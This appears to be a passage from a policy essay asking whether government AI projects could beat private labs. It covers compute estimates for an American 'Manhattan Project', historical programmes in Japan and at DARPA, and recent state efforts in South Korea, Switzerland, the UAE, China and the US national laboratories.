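Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, explained the rating's effects in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an issue of the newsletter Hyperdimensional published the week the report came out. The rating would put the government first in line for every graphics chip Nvidia sells, for the chips already in American data centres, and for equipment such as electrical transformers. The government would have to pay, and it could not seize private property.

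Priority orders change who gets the chips without increasing how many there are. If Nvidia has sold a year's production in advance, each chip that goes to a state project comes from another customer, probably an American AI company. The project would gain on those companies, but the country would have no more compute.

Ball adds that the government would also get priority access to AI companies' models and to the services of data suppliers such as Scale AI. This is an exception to premise 5. A state project with plenty of chips but no good model could save years of work by ordering one from a leading company. It is unclear to what extent such an order could cover a company's unreleased models.

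The commission wrote little about the project beyond the two recommended actions. According to Ball, the report runs to nearly 800 pages and has a detailed section on AI competition, but mentions neither AGI nor a Manhattan Project anywhere else. It therefore gives no reason to think that a state project would do better than the companies. Ball also doubted that AI would need data centres costing $100 billion, and asked what the government would add if they weren't needed. That doubt looks weaker now, given how much Anthropic has since committed to spend on compute.

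A state can also keep chips away from rivals. An American AI company cannot forbid Nvidia from selling to a Chinese competitor, but the US government can, and its export controls are the main reason China has received such a small share of the world's AI chips. The controls do not speed up an American project, but they can preserve its lead. Chessen and Martell think the controls give the United States a clear advantage in compute, which China can partly offset by using older chips in large numbers, using them more efficiently, and drawing on abundant data. Export controls are good evidence for the hardware-only claim, because the US government restricted little except chips and the equipment to make them, and the developers it restricted have stayed behind.

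### How large an American project could be

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the US government could gather if it used these powers fully. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of national income as it did on the country's biggest past projects. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US output and the Apollo programme 0.8%, equivalent to $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

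They took the larger figure and assumed three years of spending, with 80% of the money going to hardware. An H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they expected that figure to improve by 30% a year. Training at lower numerical precision doubles the speed. In practice, chips reach about 40% of their maximum, and a training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. The size of the largest possible run is then

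0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

As a check, Berg and Ho added up the AI hardware that the United States would have anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing. The total was equivalent to 27 million H100s, which they calculated could perform 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. (Using the H100's rated speed with their other assumptions, the result is about 1.8 × 10^29.) Their main estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote, and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

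Private spending has since caught up with much of this. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 is about three-quarters of the Apollo-sized budget, so government money would now make less difference than it would have in 2025. Pooling compute might still make a large difference. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year of growth in training runs. The gain looks smaller if better methods also count as progress. At the earlier rate of ten- to thirtyfold a year for compute and efficiency together, four to five times the compute amounts to five to eight months of progress.

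Electricity could be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho's estimate suggests. They calculate that the pooled chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 could supply them. They appear to have counted only 40% of the chips' maximum power because chips in training perform about 40% of their maximum number of operations. But these chips still draw most of their maximum power. Without that reduction, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas capacity.

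The government could use the Defense Production Act, which it invoked more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, to make generator suppliers fill the project's orders first. Berg and Ho also suggest requisitioning power from existing plants near the site. That might take new legislation, because Congress let the Act's explicit power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

Berg and Ho concede that they left out several difficulties. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, might finally persuade a government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply. Large orders would raise prices. A project trying to scale up its training runs several hundredfold would need intermediate runs to find out what breaks, and these take time however many chips it has. The calculation also assumes ample political support, which is hard to reconcile with the votes in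 November. It measures only training compute, so it cannot show whether a state's other powers would add anything.

### Merging the companies

Besides pooling chips, a state could bring together the researchers of rival companies and the methods those companies keep from one another. Competition law would make it hard for the leading companies to merge by themselves, but a government can grant an exemption or change the law.

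Suppose that three companies each have a secret method that doubles the efficiency of their training. A merged laboratory could use all three methods, making its training eight times as efficient as with none of them and four times as efficient as each company's was before, without any new chips. The gain would be smaller if the methods overlapped, as the published improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested did.

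Nobody outside the AI companies knows how valuable their secrets are, though Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest that some would help rivals. Pooling these companies' secrets may be the most useful thing a state could do for an AI project, apart from supplying chips.

However, the gain would come only once, and the merger would end the competition that produced the secrets. Ball asks who would choose among the companies' different technical approaches. A single project is more likely to commit to one, whereas separate companies can try several at once. The gain might also come slowly, since Google's merger took almost two years to produce benefits even though both laboratories already had the same owner.

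### Secrets, spies and visas

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the state will have to take over because companies cannot protect what they build. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the companies to work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon, though he doesn't rule out full nationalisation.

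Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that AI much smarter than people would decide wars. He reasons that China will therefore make stealing it a top priority, and that no company can resist a determined state without help from intelligence agencies. He also thinks that a company's chief executive should not command such a weapon, that competing companies would neglect safety, and that only a government could organise allies and stop the technology from spreading.

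Most of these are reasons for the state to control AI even if state control slowed the work down. Only the arguments about security and about pooling scientists and chips concern which project would be ahead. On security, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

Better security can decide which project leads, even though it does not speed up research. If the American lead is about seven months, a spy who copies the best American model erases that lead at once. The thief still needs chips to run the copy and to train a successor, but for a while the owner's extra chips give it no lead. A government can also have its own spies steal methods for a project that is behind, which could save that project months of research. These powers do not work by supplying compute, so they are a problem for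 premise 5.

A state can provide protection without running the project, for instance by sharing intelligence and guarding data centres. But even this restricts staff, and Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Some researchers would refuse to work under these conditions, and Ball asks whether the companies' many foreign employees could take part at all.

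The United States has gained a great deal from letting foreign scientists in. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in about 2019, Martin and Halina point out that many of the physicists whose work made the atomic bomb possible left Central Europe in the 1930s, a great many of them for the United States. Only a government could have admitted them to the country. A project that excluded foreigners to keep out spies would lose much of this advantage.

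Secrecy also limits what a project can learn from outsiders. Chessen and Martell argue that knowledge of AI has spread irreversibly since the transformer appeared in 2017, and that trying to restrict it would probably fail and would hold back American progress. A secret project could still read what others publish, but outsiders could not find its mistakes or improve its methods. The project would also have trouble selling its models to pay for more chips. Secrecy makes most sense for a project that is clearly ahead and has more to hide than to learn, whereas a government that starts late would have more to learn.

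### How far the atomic bomb is a guide

The comparison with the Manhattan Project has spread beyond the commission's report. In February 2025, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

Martin and Halina think the comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading because physicists already understood the basic science, including how a nucleus splits, before the project began in 1942. Most of its $2 billion went on technical problems, mainly separating enough of the right kind of uranium and making plutonium. The goal was also clear, and the first test explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked. Martin and Halina argue that AI researchers don't understand the principles of intelligence and don't agree on how to recognise AGI.

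The first half of this argument is weaker now than it was in 2019. Developers have since found that larger training runs reliably produce better models, so part of the work now resembles separating uranium, and a state could speed up that part by building data centres. The rest of the work, finding methods that use the chips better, is more like the physics that others had finished by 1942. So far as the comparison holds, it somewhat supports the hardware-only claim, because factories were the state's most expensive contribution to the bomb. But the wartime state also helped in a different way, by bringing together nearly all the relevant experts in the country.

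Martin and Halina also doubted that anyone would concentrate so much money on AI in peacetime. They put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in about nine months.

A government might also be slow to start. Aschenbrenner himself expects the state to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". After Albert Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. His colleague Leo Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. The full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. In AI, a year's delay would more than cancel the five to eight months that pooling the companies' chips might gain.

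Chessen and Martell warn that a secret American project could also provoke a race with China, which the United States might lose because China is very good at building infrastructure quickly. China could respond by pooling its own companies' chips. If both countries did this, each would have a larger leading project, but the ratio between their total stocks of chips would not change. Chessen and Martell prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, which would pay for energy, shared data and research that companies neglect. This would avoid most of the problems of secrecy but let other countries learn from the results.

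### Ownership and orders

Government ownership would not necessarily speed up an AI company's progress. In June 2026, American officials were considering a plan for the government to hold shares in leading AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

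Giving shares to the state would bring a company no chips, researchers or data, and a large donation could slow it down. If a company doubled its number of shares and gave all the new ones to the state, each existing share would be worth about half as much. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, so researchers would in effect take a pay cut unless the company made up the difference. Investors might also demand better terms in case the state later sought more shares.

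The government could pay for its shares instead. A few weeks earlier, it had agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing work in return for shares. But the leading AI companies can already raise far larger sums from private investors.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, opposes both outright ("hard") nationalisation and "soft" versions such as state shareholdings. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical solutions to support. This is a good objection to a state that directs research. It applies less to a fund that only collects dividends, though politicians who hold half the shares may eventually want to direct research too.

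In February 2026 the U.S. government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company and the Defense Department disagreed about how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

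Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

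The dispute does not seem to have slowed Anthropic much. The contract was worth about one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company released Claude Mythos Preview within months of the designation. The government also hurt itself, because its armed forces lost the use of some of the best models available. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would have been hurt much more.

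The dispute also suggests why a government might want to own a laboratory. The appeals court's majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security tasks. A government that owned the laboratory could order its managers to remove such limits. But it would still depend on researchers who might leave if they disagreed, and other companies would be eager to hire them.

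So far the US government has mostly chosen to cooperate with AI companies. In late September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on AI and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary and in effect leaves the companies to police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

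On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. When the force began, Trump had not said what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), but its members have relevant powers in their other jobs. According to Fortune, they include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. The last two could make it easier for companies to share research or for the government to recruit scientists, neither of which would require more chips.

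## The record of government AI projects

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates work that others do. Since the early 1980s, several governments have gone further by trying to build advanced AI themselves or by choosing and paying teams to build it. If premise 5 is right, these projects should have benefited from the computing hardware the state provided, but from little else it supplied.

### Japan's bet on logic

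In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which aimed to build computers that could reason. The project spent about $400 million over ten years. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo, and Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other computer makers lent it engineers. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, asked for people under 35.

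Fuchi's group chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can name everyone's grandparents. The group planned machines with about 1,000 processors that would perform up to a billion such deductions a second, and hoped to use them for translation, speech recognition and expert advice.

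The engineers built much of the hardware. Their largest machine had 512 processors, and they wrote a programming language and an operating system for it. But hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap enough to run the same kind of program. *The New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the project was ending without reaching its most ambitious goals, and that the ministry was giving the software away. The project's defenders noted that it had still trained many young computer scientists.

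The project most obviously lacked a method that worked. It had committed itself for ten years to hand-written rules, the approach that Sutton later described as losing in one field after another. But even if Fuchi had switched to neural networks in 1986, he would have had no chance of training a modern language model, because the hardware was far too slow. If each processor executed ten million instructions a second, which is a generous guess, the project's largest machine executed about five billion. An H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second, so the Japanese machine would have needed more than 500 years to do one day of the H100's work.

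Private investors made much the same mistake. The American company Symbolics sold computers designed for AI programs, lost its customers to the same cheap workstations, and filed for bankruptcy in 1993. The Japanese failure is therefore poor evidence that governments choose worse methods than companies do, though the project's ten-year plan probably made it harder to change course.

### Breakthroughs on a schedule

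Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, get money for its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. The agency wanted a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe how DARPA arranged the work in layers. Better chips would lead to faster parallel computers, which would run new software for vision, speech and reasoning. The military applications would use that software. The plan set dates for advances in every layer, including some that nobody knew how to make. When the reasoning software fell behind, the applications that depended on it had to work without it.

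The self-driving vehicle followed a kilometre of road at walking pace in 1985, but changes in light and shadow confused its vision system. DARPA gave up on the vehicle by the end of the decade. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut spending on AI, and the programme gradually turned into one for building fast computers. Roland and Shiman conclude that it did not achieve machine intelligence, though it did a lot for parallel computing.

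Both governments got better results from their hardware work than from their work on intelligence, which fits the hardware-only claim fairly well. But the Office of Technology Assessment (1985) told Congress in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* that the federal government's influence on computer design was already diminishing, because commercial sales were growing faster than sales to the federal government. The government had long influenced design by paying for research and buying the newest machines.

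One by-product of Strategic Computing, a small neural network called ALVINN that learned to steer a van, looks more important now than it did then. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were also working on vehicles for DARPA, built ALVINN and trained it on Warp, a parallel computer developed with DARPA's money. The programme had paid for a good university group and a fast computer, and a doctoral student used both to create a neural network that the schedule had not called for.

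### Patient money for universities

Yudkowsky's 2011 remark that long-term government funding works is better supported than his remark about big government projects. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA provided most of the American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field had private backing. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped organise the workshop. IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, but government agencies kept funding it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky began with an oral agreement that gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they supervised some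 of the graduate students supported by a military-funded laboratory.

DARPA set up an office for computing research in 1962 and concentrated its AI money on a few centres, mainly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For the first 10 to 15 years, the leading researchers could work with essentially no concern for immediate applications. DARPA also bought hardware, and in 1965 Stanford upgraded its computers with extra DARPA money.

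The National Research Council credits this period with turning AI into a formal discipline and with producing techniques that later spread through programming. The Council relied partly on interviews with leaders of the research centres, who had good reason to view the funding favourably. Most of the research was on logic and hand-written rules, so it led less directly to today's models than the word "revolution" suggests.

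In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began funding a programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, when few other researchers were interested in them. Eight years later Hinton's students trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games. The group needed very little hardware, but the state had paid salaries and supported the research for years before this result.

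Google then bought the small company that Hinton and the students had founded. Canada's money sped up AI everywhere, but it did not give a Canadian government project the lead, because the researchers published their method and were free to leave. Long-term funding is therefore an exception to the idea that governments can contribute only computing hardware, but it does little for a government that wants its own project to be ahead next year.

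University researchers also need more hardware now than they did in 2012. The *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes shared campus clusters in the United States with a few hundred data-centre chips, while some company clusters have tens of thousands. Many research groups rely on graduate students to repair the machines. Academics now choose questions that their equipment can handle, so a shortage of chips limits what long-term funding can achieve.

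### South Korea's contest

South Korea has run the most informative recent experiment, because its government offered several teams the same kinds of help and published their results. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five groups of companies and universities to build national AI models. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the AI business of the games company NC led four of them, and the start-up Upstage led the fifth. The support totaled 200 billion won, or about $150 million, according to *5 consortia selected* (The Korea Times, 2025).

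The ministry wanted models that performed 95% as well as the world's best. It planned to test the teams every six months and eliminate one each time until two were left in 2027. The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reports that renting 1,000 chips for one team for half a year would cost the state 31 billion won, about $23 million. The ministry did not give SK Telecom and Naver chips at first, because it was renting chips from them for the other teams.

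All five teams asked for data. The ministry set aside about 10 billion won for shared datasets, including some from the national archives, the statistics office and the patent office. It added broadcast video worth 20 billion won and gave each team 2.8 billion won to prepare its own data. Only Upstage asked for help with staff. The other teams may have had enough researchers, or, like the American researchers in CSET's survey, they may have doubted that a government could find better ones.

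The rules also restricted the teams by requiring each to train its model from scratch, starting from new random connection strengths. In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for using ready-made components that turn video and audio into a form a language model can read. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the components were free for anyone to use, but Naver had not retrained them. Using them would have saved work for a project that only aimed to build the most capable model, but the Korean government wanted a model that no foreign owner could restrict.

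LG came first in that round with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. NC AI was also eliminated, which left the contest one team short, so the ministry held a second selection and chose the start-up Motif Technologies. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project* says the new team would get the equivalent of 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the same data support as its rivals, and six months to build a model.

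### Similar chips, different results

The four remaining teams released their new models in July 2026. The table shows the models' sizes (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*), their scores on the Artificial Analysis index of model capability, and the ministry's final marks (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*).

| Team | Parameters (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) | Capability index | Ministry's mark out of 100 |
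|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 314 | 13 | 47 | 65.8 |
| Upstage | 250 | 15 | 37 | 69.9 |
| SK Telecom | 688 | 33 | 35 | 70.6 |
| LG AI Research | 750 | 37 | 31 | 69.0 |

SemiAnalysis noted that the two start-ups beat the two conglomerates on the index with models less than half the size. Although Motif had joined last, it had the best model from any country except the United States and China. The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, described Motif as a company with a small research staff (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). Some people suspected that a team had tuned its model to the tests, so the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

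Motif and LG received roughly equal help from the state, but Motif scored 16 points higher. That gap is as large as the one between Motif and the best model in the world at the time, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus that scored 63. Better methods and better researchers most likely explain the difference between the Korean teams, and neither came from the government. Because state help was roughly equal, the state's chips and data don't explain the difference. The size of the parent company doesn't either, which supports premise 4.

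LG and SK Telecom could also use chips of their own, which complicates the comparison. If they did, their low scores are even harder to blame on hardware. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) quotes the co-head of LG's laboratory as saying that LG needed a much larger model to compete with the world's leaders, and that slower gains this time were part of learning to build one. LG's decision to build a larger model might look better after another round.

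The ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif in August. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth about four. The other points came from the ministry's own tests, from experts, and from users who tried the models. LG beat Motif by 2.4 points with the experts and 4.8 with the users, which more than cancelled Motif's lead on the index. Ryu said that Motif had done less well on how usable and widely applicable its model was (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). This was a reasonable way to choose a supplier for Korean industry, but it led a government that was trying to reach the frontier to drop its most capable team.

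None of the teams came close to the ministry's target of 95% of frontier performance, which would have required a score above 57, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). Upstage released a better model, Solar Pro 4, the same month, but it scored only 42 (Money Today, 2026). Artificial Analysis has evidently changed its index since then, so these scores can't be compared with the 53 that Gemini 4 Argon received later.

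Hardware is a good explanation for this larger gap. A B200 does about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and training uses perhaps 40% of that. Over six months, 768 of them could perform

768 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.7 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

Even if the team spent nothing on experiments, that is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-5, a model a year older. For the next round, the ministry raised the number of chips to about 1,000 per team, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute about every seven hours, though part of that spending was to serve customers.

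The state's data does not seem to have given Korean companies an advantage even in Korean. Researchers at Seoul National University tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 Korean-language questions, and foreign models had the top score in all seven areas (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). The margin was 3.7 percentage points in basic science but 23.6 in common sense and context, where local knowledge should have helped. The researchers tested older Korean models, though, so the contest's data may have helped the newer ones.

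### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

By the autumn of 2026 the Korean government had decided that the contest could not produce a frontier model. Critics complained that it spread resources across several companies and took too long to pick a winner. The state was also buying far more chips than the contestants received. According to the OECD, it was spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 chips for the whole country.

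In response, the ministry plans to start a separate frontier project in March 2027. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) gives the amounts in the budget proposal.

| What the state would pay for | Billion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips | 3,850 | 82% |
| About a trillion tokens of high-quality data | 800 | 17% |
| A programme for AI talent | 25 | 0.5% |

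After trying to offer chips, data and staff, the government chose to put more than four-fifths of the new money into chips. Officials had seen the teams' work up close, so their choice is some evidence for the hardware-only claim. But the companies would still provide the researchers, and the data budget is substantial, at about 0.06 US cents a token. That is about 40% of what the text would cost to write at the minimum wage Kandpal and Raffel assumed.

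Korean officials also changed their minds about how to organise the work. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the ministry asked the contestants whether to hand out more chips and let them keep competing, or to pool everything. The companies said competing at the frontier would require pooling. Ryu acknowledged that the contest had stigmatised the losers. The state now plans to buy shares in the new venture instead of giving grants, so that the public can share in any profits. Private investors will also have to contribute.

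Politics has already affected the plan. The ministry first considered giving the frontier project to the contest's two winners, which would each have received 10,000 chips or more instead of 1,000. It then decided to invite new applications because it worried about accusations of favouritism. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026) reports that an opposition lawmaker objected to the project's size, which he put at 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. In late October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, could not say whether the project would be a new company.

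The delay is harmful because the frontier keeps advancing. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the original contest was itself meant to produce a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The contest will continue alongside the new project, with two finalists expected in February. On 2 December parliament passed a science ministry budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI (김, 2026, *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*).

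Even if the project receives all 16 trillion won, that is about $12 billion, little more than Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. The 10,000 new chips will probably have less computing power than the 100,000 that xAI was running in 2024. If the project falls short, a lack of hardware will again be enough to explain why, so the outcome won't show whether Korea's researchers could have led with more of it.

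### Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

Switzerland's national model, Apertus, allows a sharper comparison, because Meta had already trained a model of the same size on about the same amount of text. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released 14 months earlier, took about the same number.

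Apertus scored clearly lower than the Llama model on common English tests of knowledge and mathematics. It also used more training compute than Epoch AI estimates was used for DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model. The Swiss state supplied a supercomputer with more than 10,000 modern chips, so a lack of hardware does not explain why Apertus fell behind DeepSeek. Its developers had less experience with the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason.

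The Swiss researchers also had different goals from DeepSeek's. They published their training data and code, covered more than 1,000 languages, and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even when the objection came after the text was collected. These choices somewhat lowered the model's performance on English tests. Apertus is good evidence that chips alone are not enough, but it provides little evidence of how well the same people would have done if they had been trying to beat DeepSeek.

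The United Arab Emirates came closer to the leading AI developers for a while. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in May 2023, and it topped a popular ranking of open-weight models. In September the institute released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, more than Google had used for PaLM the year before.

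Money and rented chips therefore gave a small state one of the best open models in the world within months. But Falcon 180B used about four and a half times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 and was only slightly better in the same ranking. GPT-4, released six months earlier and trained with about five times Falcon's compute, was well ahead of both. Several of Falcon's developers left in 2023 to found a company, Adaptive ML, and the institute later concentrated on smaller models. The Emirates could certainly have paid for a larger successor, so a lack of money does not explain why Falcon stopped competing with the leading models. The loss of staff may explain it, or the institute may have decided that open models from Meta and the Chinese companies had made the effort pointless.

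The Emirates are now getting hardware in a different way, through Stargate UAE, which 김 describes as a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi that the local company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. A gigawatt could run and cool something like 680,000 H100 chips, which would be enough for a frontier project. But OpenAI has its own researchers and models, so the site's results won't show what the Emirates' researchers could do with that hardware.

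### What Chinese industrial policy has added

China's government has supported AI more broadly than any of these countries. In 2017 it announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it named a "national team" of companies, each responsible for one field. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision.

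Of those five, only Alibaba has regularly produced some of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek, founded by a hedge fund, and Moonshot were not on the list because neither existed yet. Officials in 2017 were choosing companies for particular uses of AI, before anyone knew how much general language models would matter, so this is weak evidence that they choose badly. It does suggest that companies did not need official favour to reach the front of Chinese AI.

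In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren found that Chinese subsidies tended to go to less productive companies and did not make them more productive afterwards. They studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges between 2007 and 2018. The result should apply only loosely to AI projects, because few of these companies worked on AI and officials sometimes subsidise a company to protect jobs.

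RAND's report *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about state support for AI itself, which it predicts will speed up Chinese progress, partly through subsidised compute but also through research and education. Education is probably the strongest example. China's education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities in 2019, and hundreds more followed. Private companies such as DeepSeek then hired graduates of public universities, so the state supplied much of their talent without directing their work.

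A state laboratory also gave some of these companies an early start. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with government backing, released Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, though it used only some of them at a time. Tang Jie, who led the work, also co-founded Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who contributed to it, later founded Moonshot. Both companies later overtook the academy. The researchers and their experience were valuable, but the researchers achieved more after moving to companies that could raise private money and sell a product.

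State-backed computing hardware has had mixed results. Local governments in China encouraged the construction of hundreds of data centres during the AI boom of 2023 and 2024. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that many stood idle, and cited Chinese outlets which said that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Some sites were remote, and some had chips poorly suited to what customers wanted. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was short of advanced chips. A government can evidently pay for a lot of computing hardware without getting it to the people who could use it best.

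### American laboratories with their own chips

The US government already owns computers on the scale of a company's training cluster. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 AMD chips, but scientists use it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. When Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted a strong reasoning model in 2025, it arranged to run one of OpenAI's on its Venado supercomputer. Apparently it was easier to bring in a model built on another organisation's research than to train an equally good one.

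The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, could change how the laboratories use their machines. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories, and use them to train scientific AI models and build agents that test ideas and automate experiments. The government would supply chips, data, scientists and direction together, which no government managed in the other projects.

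The mission's first months were mostly preparation. The department announced more than $320 million in investments, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part. In February 2026 the department listed 26 scientific and technical challenges in subjects such as fusion energy, materials and the electricity grid. Success on these would show that laboratory data helps in particular sciences, but would not necessarily bring the laboratories closer to having the best general model.

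The department also plans to build a machine that could support such a model. Solstice, which it announced in October 2025, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and be built with Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. No government has yet given its own researchers that much modern hardware and told them to build the most capable AI they can. Even at Argonne, scientists in many fields will want time on the machine, and the laboratory will have to compete with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a small group of experienced model builders.
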